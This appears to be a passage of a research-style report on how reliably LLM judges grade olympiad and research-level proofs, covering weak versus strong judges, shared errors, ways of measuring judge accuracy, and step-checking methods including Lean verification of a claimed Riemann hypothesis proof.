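This is good evidence about Claude Opus 5's ability to write proofs, and some evidence that the panel does not reject sound ones. A false alarm from any one of the three judges was enough to reject a proof, and none of them raised one on the six proofs that the experts confirmed. But six proofs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A panel that wrongly rejected a fifth of all sound proofs would still pass six in a row about 26% of the time.

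The result provides no evidence about the panel's sensitivity to flaws, because the experts found no flawed proofs. A judge that approved every proof without reading it would have agreed with the experts equally well. The six perfect marks also do not establish that the other 18 proofs were sound. If one in ten of the accepted proofs had a flaw, a random sample of six would contain no flawed proofs about half the time.

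Kappa isn't useful here either. When both markers give every proof a 7, the agreement expected by chance is already perfect, so the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa remains unstable when a few marks differ. Suppose an expert and a judge each give nine proofs a 7 and one proof a 6, but disagree about which proof deserves the 6. The judge has missed the one subtle flaw there was to find. Kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance, although their marks never differ by more than a point.

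Gemini 2.5 Pro also did best at marking complete proofs when it graded in a single pass. Anthropic could test the panel more directly by damaging some of the 24 proofs, as Ospanov and colleagues did with the USAMO solutions, and submitting them to the same three judges along with intact copies.

Such a test could also show whether the panel favors proofs by a related model. Anthropic developed two of the three judges as well as Claude Opus 5. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but marked o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low. Favoritism by the Claude judges could not have passed a proof by itself, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also had to approve it. However, all three judges used the same marking schemes, so an omission in a scheme could have misled the whole panel.

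## Whether a judge must be as capable as the model it grades

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, was one of the judges that approved Claude Opus 5's olympiad proofs. Arrangements like this are hard to avoid, because there is often no stronger model to grade a developer's newest one.

The argument that such grading can still be reliable has four premises. The author here is the model that wrote the solution.

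1. Checking a step takes less ability than finding it.
2. A judge that is asked to check the steps does check them.
3. The judge's mistakes are not the author's mistakes.
4. People can measure the judge's error rate on work that they cannot grade themselves.

A judge that is able to check a step may not do so, or it may check carefully and still accept a false step for the same reason the model that wrote it did. Even a judge with neither fault is of limited use if nobody can tell how often it is wrong.

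### Is checking easier than finding?

Finding two factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633. Many steps in mathematics are likewise easier to check than to find. But if a solution states without proof that an equation has no other roots, a judge may have to find the missing argument itself. And if a step relies on a fact, the judge has to know the fact or look it up.

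*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether smaller models can grade olympiad proofs as well as the largest ones. The judges were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. They had no reference proof or marking scheme, and passed or failed proofs that human experts had already graded.

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues consider this a small gap for such a large difference in scale, but the weakest judge's average error rate was still nearly twice the strongest judge's (23.4% against 12.3%). The smaller models' extra errors came mostly from accepting flawed proofs. On average, their rate of missing flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models' rate, while false-alarm rates differed by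 only 1.1 points.

The smaller models were also less consistent. Each judge graded every proof three times with the same prompt, and the smaller models' three verdicts matched up to 25 percentage points less often.

Prompt wording could matter more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points because the model then rejected many correct proofs.

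To test whether the smaller models were capable of finding the errors, the researchers took 140 flawed proofs and had a coding agent write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The agent aimed for a set in which at least one prompt would expose the error in each proof, and it ended with 12 prompts. One has the judge try to repair the proof and fail it if it needs repairs. Another has the judge look for a counterexample to every lemma. Together, the 12 prompts exposed all but three of the 140 errors according to the paper's detailed account, or all but five according to its summary. The strictest single prompt exposed 108.

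This is good evidence that GPT-OSS-120B was more capable than its ordinary verdicts suggested, but the count is biased in its favor. The agent developed the prompts on the same 140 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B also helped decide whether it had found the right error, by comparing its report with a description from GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers inspected only 15 of those descriptions.

False alarms also accumulate over 12 prompts, as they do over the steps of a long solution, and some prompts alone wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. A person would then have to work out which reports to believe.

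Naik and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of prompts and accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favorable. This method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models, although the researchers had tuned the prompts for a different model. On another dataset, GPT-OSS-120B with these prompts missed 14% of flawed proofs, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting missed 5%.

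However, a smaller judge isn't necessarily weaker than the model that wrote the proof. The proofs come from datasets published in 2025, so the models that wrote them are older than several of the judges. The paper doesn't report how many of the problems each judge could solve. Its results show that small judges can come close to large ones, but they don't show that a judge can grade the work of a model more capable than itself.

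Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found no gap between the best cheap judges and frontier models, but these judges had much more help. Each saw a reference proof and a general grading rubric, though not the problem's own marking scheme. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences could be due to chance, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. Grading the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

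Grayzel suggests that having a reference proof leaves the judge with less work to do, and does not claim that the results carry over to grading without one. The reference may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting, which raised its agreement with the experts from 72% to 84% on a separate sample. Naik and colleagues did not use high reasoning for the small models in their main results.

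*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al.) provides the strongest evidence against the first premise. Each judge answered questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and graded other models' responses to those questions. The table shows each judge's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last two columns cover the same questions.

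| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Four of the five judges agreed with people much less on questions that the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Part of the drop could be because the questions a judge gets wrong are probably also harder to grade. But giving the judges a correct reference restored agreement on the same responses, so their main problem was not knowing the answer. With a human-written reference, Qwen 2.5 7B even agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one (0.63 against 0.48 over all questions).

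These models are old, and newer ones can answer many more questions, but the type of question may matter more than the age of the models. One of the finance questions asks how an accounting standard treats short leases, and a judge that doesn't know the rule cannot work it out by reading the response carefully. A proof is supposed to contain its own reasons, so a judge can check more of it without outside knowledge.

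The first premise is therefore safest when the judge is stronger than the author, though such a judge hardly needs it. It is plausible for an equal judge when the argument is self-contained. For a weaker judge, it holds fairly well when the judge is given a correct reference, but the hardest problems are the least likely to have one. Without a reference, as Krumdick and colleagues point out, the verdicts should become less informative as the capability gap widens, because there will be more questions the judge cannot answer.

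### Does the judge check?

Naik and colleagues also read proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had wrongly accepted, and described two ways it failed. In one case, the proof combined two inequalities invalidly, and the judge repeated the same reasoning and approved it. In the other, the proof lacked a necessary justification, and the judge made one up and treated it as part of the proof. With a different prompt, the same model caught both errors.

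A more capable judge will not automatically avoid these failures, because they are not due to a lack of ability. Sun and colleagues measured a production-evaluation gap in much stronger models, which is consistent with this.

A judge that does not check the reasoning may rely on how convincing it sounds. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had judges decide whether an answer was correct, first with the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it. In the main test, the answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that got only 23.2% of 500 factual questions right. Its reasoning was often fluent but built on an early mistake. For example, when asked who appears in the video for a Green Day song, it placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned smoothly to the wrong name.

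The table gives the results for four judges, recalculated from the paper's figures as shares of the wrong and right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Balanced accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 84% → 96% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 89% → 83% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
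| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 91% → 75% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 91% → 56% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

Seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept almost every answer, but Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall agreement with the correct labels did rise from 75.8% to 84.0%. However, most of the answers in this test were wrong, so a judge could raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected far more right answers once it saw the reasoning, and its balanced accuracy fell. Of the three stronger judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only slightly.

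The weak judge was misled just as easily in mathematics. On 500 grade-school problems, the model being graded gave 30 wrong answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 12 of them when it saw only the answers and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 9 without the reasoning and 11 with it.

All the judges were more likely to accept wrong answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning. This matters for grading the newest models, whose mistakes will usually come with even more polished explanations.

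Tu and colleagues then disrupted the reasoning by inserting four true statements that had no bearing on whether the answer was correct, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the statements came at the end, and only 18.4% when they came at the beginning. Since 44.8% of the answers in this test were right, GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the right answers in the last case.

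This study is limited as evidence about process grading because the judges assessed the answer rather than the steps, and gave their verdicts without first writing out any reasoning. A judge that works through each step before giving a verdict may be harder to sway.

Still, no judge can be assumed to check an answer, whether the judge is weaker than the model it grades, equally capable, or stronger. A weaker judge is the most likely to accept a fluent explanation, but an equal judge may do the same. Qwen3-8B accepted about 61% of its own factual answers, both when judging immediately after answering and when acting as a separate judge, though only 36.6% were right. A stronger judge is harder to persuade, but it may doubt right answers instead of checking them.

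### Do the judge and the author make the same mistakes?

Suppose that two judges each miss 20% of flawed solutions. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Models often have similar training data, however, so one judge's misses may make the other's more likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

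joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two judges' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 0.2 and the correlation is 0.5, both judges miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of errors. The second judge then catches only 40% of what the first one missed, instead of the 80% it would catch if the misses were independent. The first judge could also be the model that wrote the solution, rereading it before submitting it.

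Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations in 15 open models that judged true-or-false claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72. In the models' written answers, the correlation between errors averaged 0.25, which would give joint misses of 8% in the example. The researchers note that errors might be more closely correlated when one model judges text that the other wrote.

A more accurate judge may help more than one from a different developer. With probes that read the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each judge's own miss rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 6.8%. In the actual data, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors slightly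 with one kind of probe and increased them slightly with another.

Judges also tend to favor models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 9 judges with 39 other models on thousands of difficult exam questions. Its measure of similarity starts from how often two models give the same answer and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

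The judges had no reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the models, every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

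Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This may be because capable models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on the same few hard or badly worded ones. That would be less worrying than a shared misunderstanding, but a judge would be no better at catching those errors.

More recent studies differ on how much judges' errors overlap when they check work against a list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper judges called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of one decision model, and errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap among GPT-5.4, Gemini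 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, whose sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding tasks.

Some of that overlap would occur by chance. If overlap means the errors both judges made divided by all the errors either made, two independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would overlap by 43%. At that error rate, an overlap of 16.1% would therefore be fairly close to independence. This is encouraging for anyone who combines leading models from different companies.

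The premise is weakest when a model judges its own responses. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, especially when they had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found that, among ten models, the more self-consistent ones repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' medical exam scores. A self-consistent model applies the same standards when it writes and when it judges. The paper measured this with a score that combines 12 tests. In one of them, a model writes a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason and then judges whether the reason supports the answer.

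That result is suggestive at best. The study compared only a handful of models, and within a single model, self-consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it. It also measured whether models repeated mistakes, not whether they approved them when judging. The link between self-consistency and mistakes depended heavily on one test, in which a model writes a right answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. This is similar to grading a solution that has a correct answer but flawed reasoning. A judge that tolerates incomplete explanations in its own writing may well tolerate them in the solutions it grades.

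*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models grade work by other models better than work by people. This seems at first to conflict with the idea that models share blind spots, which might be expected to make them worse at grading each other. The study collected 224 answers that high-school students had written to 14 exam problems, and had language models write another 224 in the style of students. Experts marked both sets. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the expert's mark.

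| Judge | Model-written solutions | Students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

A second human marker agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of 50 students' solutions, so unclear marking rules do not explain the low scores in the last column. Untidy writing does not explain much either, because the judge was still at least two marks off on 89% of 72 badly misjudged solutions after Mao and colleagues rewrote them in a standard style. They found that the models' errors fell into tighter, more predictable groups than the students', and suggest that judges are worse at following unfamiliar reasoning.

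This result doesn't support the premise, because judges that read model-written reasoning more easily may still miss the errors they would make themselves, and the study did not compare those errors with others. The models were also imitating students, so their mistakes may not resemble those a capable model makes in a genuine attempt to solve a problem. The result mainly suggests that a judge tested on model-written solutions may do much worse on real students' work.

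A judge weaker than the model that wrote the reasoning (the author) can, in principle, be useful because it makes different mistakes. Suppose the author misses 20% of its own errors when rereading its work. With an independent judge that misses 40%, both would miss 8% of the errors, whereas with a judge that misses 20% but whose misses correlate with the author's at 0.5, both would miss 12%. If the weaker judge's misses also correlate with the author's, even at 0.25, the share both miss rises to about 13% and the weaker judge loses its advantage. On this premise, a stronger judge is the safest choice because the share both miss can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates. Judges as capable as the author vary the most, since they include both the author itself and an unrelated model from another company.

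### Can anyone measure the judge's errors?

Measuring a judge's error rate requires knowing which solutions are flawed. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose, with sound and flawed answers in subjects from medicine to Lojban, an invented language with a strict logical grammar. Experts recorded where each error was or what was wrong. A judge had to identify the same error, and another language model decided whether the judge's description matched the expert's.

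The paper also reports baselines, but these come from very different sources. The table shows how often the best model and each baseline identified the recorded error.

| Material | Best model | Baseline | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority vote of three clinicians |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
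| Graduate-level science | 69.1% | 78.5% | The model o3, shown a correct solution and the flawed one |
| University-level theorems | 87.4% | 90.5% | The model o3, shown a correct solution and the flawed one |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
| Such arguments with a right conclusion and wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% | Human experts |

The baselines for science and theorems are stand-ins for human experts. They show that a model given the correct solution could find errors that the judges missed, but they do not show how well people would do. Even then, o3's answer for the location of the first error differed from the recorded one in about a fifth of the science solutions.

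The last row comes closest to testing for flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, and it has by far the lowest scores. Each argument there correctly states whether a program works but gets the reasons wrong. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right.

That row is not enough to conclude that the best model is a better judge than the experts, or that it misses 60% of such flaws. An expert who matched the record only 26.4% of the time may have overlooked the recorded errors or named different faults that were just as real. The same is true of the model. The researchers acknowledge that the low agreement among experts may reflect ambiguity in the task. Skilled programmers can read these programs, so measurement was unreliable here even though the work was well within human ability.

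A panel may do better than a single expert. The lone clinician did poorly on the medical questions, while three clinicians voting together did well on surgery. But the tasks differed, so panel size is only one possible reason.

When experts cannot grade a problem, evaluators usually measure the judge's error rate on problems that experts can grade and assume that it carries over. That assumption can fail even between similar tests. Grayzel found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best of three cheap judges on one set of olympiad proofs and Gemma-4-31B was the worst, but their positions were reversed on a second set with the same prompt and settings. Moving from problems that experts can grade to problems that they cannot would be a much larger change.

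Researchers can sometimes detect errors without expert labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two must be true. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error, and a program can establish this without doing the arithmetic. Suppose the judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they both accept the true one too. The method then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

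In the other four pairs, at least one judge rejects the true claim, so the pair of judges does not fully contradict itself. The most consistent judges produce the fewest contradictions, even if they share many errors. The method can therefore show that judges are unreliable, but a low count doesn't show that they are reliable. The method is also hard to apply to missing or circular steps, which have no obvious opposite.

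Researchers can also plant errors in solutions to hard problems, as they have done with easier ones, if they know the original solutions are sound. In mathematics, a computer-checked formal proof could establish this even when no person has followed the whole argument. This method measures how well the judge finds planted errors, which may be easier to see than the errors a highly capable model makes itself.

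A stronger judge is also harder to evaluate, because when it disagrees with experts, the experts may be wrong. If 5% of the expert labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which a panel of cheap judges had disagreed with the human graders, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the judges on 18. Many of these decisions depended on a single point, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it, so an even stronger model may not settle them.

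People can measure the errors of a judge that is weaker than the model it grades, or equally capable, reasonably well as long as they can grade the model's solutions themselves. When they cannot, they have no reliable verdict to check the judge against, so a weaker judge is no easier to measure than a strong one. Agreement between the model and an equally capable judge cannot replace that verdict if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

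## Methods that make a judge check the steps

Judges often accept errors they can detect. GPT-OSS-120B accepted flawed proofs under one prompt but found their errors under another, and GPT-5.4 noted that the steps of a solution were out of order but still gave it full marks. Voting over many prompts, choosing a mark with a bandit algorithm and withholding the reference answer can all change the verdict, but they don't control how closely the judge reads the solution. Other methods give the judge a narrower task or use a program for part of the checking.

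### Naming the types of error

A missing step is hard to notice because there is no text to object to. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to tell the judge that steps may be missing. They used moral judgments instead of mathematics, with a model that looks at a picture and a short description, reasons step by step, and decides whether the behavior is acceptable.

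The researchers added three kinds of errors to sound explanations. An omission removes a step that the verdict depends on, a contradiction makes a step conflict with an earlier one, and a hallucination adds a detail that is not in the picture or the text. They then compared three prompts.

| Prompt | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
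|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three types and asks which is present | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also tells the judge to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types raised detection of omissions by 48 points without adding false alarms, so balanced accuracy for omissions rose from 0.56 to 0.80. With the third prompt, the judge caught still more omissions but raised so many false alarms that balanced accuracy fell to 0.70. It also caught fewer errors of the other two types, perhaps because it was fitting everything into the category it had been told to look for.

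The 48 points may overstate the benefit. While building the test, the researchers had a judge with the same definitions confirm each planted error, and redid the edit if the judge could not. This would have removed many of the omissions that such a judge tends to miss.

Park and colleagues raise the broader problem that the person writing the prompt must already suspect the type of error. The errors that most need catching may be ones nobody thought to define. Even naming the type may not be enough. Sun and colleagues gave their judges a marked example of a solution with shuffled steps, and many still passed such solutions.

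People also had trouble with omissions. In the same study, 800 online participants each read one explanation and answered the general question about errors. They flagged 39% of omissions, 69% of contradictions and 15.5% of sound explanations. When the final judgment was wrong according to the benchmark, participants were more suspicious but no better at telling good reasoning from bad. They flagged 48% of omissions when the judgment was wrong and 31% when it was right, but they also flagged more sound explanations (27% compared with 4%).

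### Linking each step to its premises

In a long solution, a judge can lose track of which earlier results a step depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have the judge write these links down first. Suppose Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each and 2 notebooks at $5 each, and a solution works out what she spends:

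1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = $14.
2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = $10.
3. The total is 14 + 10 = $24.

The judge first lists the premises of each step. Steps 1 and 2 need only the question, while step 3 needs steps 1 and 2. The judge then checks each calculation separately and finds the mistake in step 1. Next it checks whether each step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution. Step 3 passes both checks, but a program traces its premises back to step 1 and labels step 3 an accumulation error, meaning a valid step that depends on a false one.

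If step 3 instead says 12 + 10 = $22, the final answer is right, but step 1 is still wrong, and step 3 no longer follows from its premises because step 1 gave 14. The judges in the study by Taşaltı and colleagues overlooked this kind of flaw. A judge that looks at one step at a time has two chances to catch it, at step 1 and at step 3.

The researchers tested seven models on solutions that a small Llama model wrote to problems from four collections. They summarize the improvement as 6 to 16 percentage points in the share of steps labeled correctly, but their full results range from a 5-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems to a 17-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B on grade-school problems.

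Much of the gain came from accumulation errors. In grade-school solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on these steps, but only from 48% to 55% on steps that were themselves wrong. At least with GPT-4o, the overall gain therefore overstates the benefit for finding the first mistake. Llama 3.1 70B improved more on steps that were themselves wrong, from 61% to 75%.

The method also raised more false alarms. In competition solutions with right answers, GPT-4o labeled 98.6% of steps correctly when it saw the full context and 91.8% when it saw only the premises. If nearly all of these steps were sound and its mistakes were independent, its chance of passing a sound ten-step solution would fall from 87% to 43%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the drop is probably smaller. Missed premises are one likely cause of the false alarms. GPT-4o found only about 90% of the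 premises in competition solutions, and a sound step looks unsupported if the judge leaves out one of its premises.

Mukherjee and colleagues report no separate results for flaws behind right answers, so the study does not show how well the method catches them. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the labels treated as correct, and the researchers disagreed with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked.

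They also found that, on grade-school problems, GPT-4o labeled 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions where the Llama model had made its own mistakes. Tests that use planted errors may therefore make judges look better than they are.

### Running the calculations

A program can do some of this checking more reliably than a model. In *VeryTrace*, by Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), a language model rewrites the solution in a small formal language. Each step lists its premises, and each calculation becomes an executable expression. A program runs these expressions and rejects any step that cites a later one, which exposes circular arguments. A model then judges the remaining inferences one at a time.

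The translator could hide a flaw by adding a fact that the solution needs. To prevent this, one model extracts the facts from the question before another model sees the solution. This protection is incomplete because the researchers also tell the second model to add any assumption that the solution states. The invented principles in the VAIR solution about Jeff's trucks could therefore enter the translation as assumptions.

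On grade-school solutions from *ProcessBench*, the system caught 90.3% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.89. Few of the solutions with correct answers in this set contain an error, so the score mostly measures how well the system catches errors that led to wrong answers.

The benefit of running calculations depends on the subject. A program handled 81% of the calculation checks in competition mathematics but only 3% in puzzles about family relationships. Longer solutions also need more checks, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very long ones require a lot of computation.

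### Testing a solution by its consequences

A judge may be unable to assess the steps directly when a problem is too hard for it. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* proposes an indirect test, based on the idea that the method in a correct solution should help with similar problems. A model receives the original problem, a candidate solution and a related problem with a known answer. It tries the related problem many times, and the candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

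One of the problems, about a symmetry group of type D₈, reduces to counting sets called left cells, of which there are 11,504. A wrong solution makes the same reduction but then counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A related problem is to find the same quantity for a group of type E₇. A model that imitates the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects there too.

The researchers collected research-level problems from mathematicians. Each original problem had an expert's solution and nine model-written solutions, four of which were correct. The table compares scoring by consequences with asking the same model to rate each solution from 1 to 10. The last two columns show how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

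| Model | Top-rated solution is correct, judge | Top-rated solution is correct, consequences | Correct beats wrong, judge | Correct beats wrong, consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

Both methods used 64 runs per solution and similar amounts of text, so extra computation does not explain the difference. The advantage was largest on problems the model could rarely solve.

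Judges were especially poor at recognizing solutions by experts, who often write tersely. GPT-OSS-120B rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of problems, compared with 83% when it scored solutions by their consequences. The researchers suspect that judges favor long answers in a conventional format.

They also examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average when GPT-OSS-120B judged them but below average when scored by their consequences. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need, 77 contained incorrect reasoning, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. These cases illustrate how polished writing can mislead a judge, but they can't be used to estimate how often the new method fails, because the researchers selected cases in which it had done better.

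The method misses the flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer through an unproven rule, such as one that infers the sum of the first hundred odd numbers from three cases. The rule is true, so it will help a model add up the first two hundred odd numbers, and the solution will score well despite its missing proof. A harmless slip also won't lower the score if the model can correct it. The method should be better at catching a guess with no reasoning, which gives the model nothing to reuse.

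Scoring a solution by its consequences also requires suitable related problems. The mathematicians received about $600 for each set of a main problem, its variants and their solutions. Models can write the variants, but if these are too easy, the solver succeeds whichever solution it is given. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top-rated solution was correct 93.5% of the time when it judged directly and 85.6% when it scored by consequences. Scores from eight runs were usually close to those from 64, so using eight would save computation. A low score does not show where the error is.

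### Checking each inference with a theorem prover

A judge can also fail by repairing a solution as it reads. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this in *LogicGraph* with logic puzzles that each give rules, facts and a conclusion to prove. A language model translates each step of a solution into symbols. Prover9, a program that searches for logical proofs, then tests whether the premises cited in that step alone imply its conclusion.

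One solution derived the statement "Controlled" from the statements "Operational" and "Dispensers" but did not cite Rule 5, the required rule that these two statements together imply "Controlled". The model judges passed the step, apparently supplying the rule themselves. Prover9 rejected it because the two cited statements do not imply "Controlled" without the rule.

This flaw is fairly mild because Rule 5 was one of the puzzle's rules, so the conclusion was true and a teacher might accept the step. But a judge with this habit could also supply a rule that is false or that the problem never gave.

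Prover9 can also correct a judge that is too strict. Another solution used three premises: either A or B is true, A rules out an infection, and B rules it out too. It concluded in a single step that there was no infection. The step is valid and Prover9 accepted it, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it.

The same model did much better as a translator than as a judge. When it judged the steps with a reference solution, its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 77% of steps and 71% of whole proofs. When it translated the steps for Prover9 to check, without a reference solution, the verdicts matched on 99% and 95%. However, these puzzles are unusually easy to translate because Wu and colleagues generated them from logical formulas. The annotators also co-wrote the paper.

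### How Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ordinary mathematics needs a richer formal language. Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013, is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. It reduces the need for repeated manual checking, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a long-standing burden on mathematicians.

An author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. To get from *xa* = *xb* to *a* = *b*, for example, the author has to prove that *x* is not zero. Mang and colleagues found that skipping such a condition was the most common flaw behind right answers in their sample, and Lean would reject a proof that skipped it. Lean can fill some small gaps automatically, but it has to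 construct a proof of the missing step, unlike a judge that fills in the step without proving it.

The largest test of this approach came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes information about the prime numbers, lie on a single line. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

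The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed the week before:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
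- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement? The community put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the proof.
- Could the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel? Several other checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted it.

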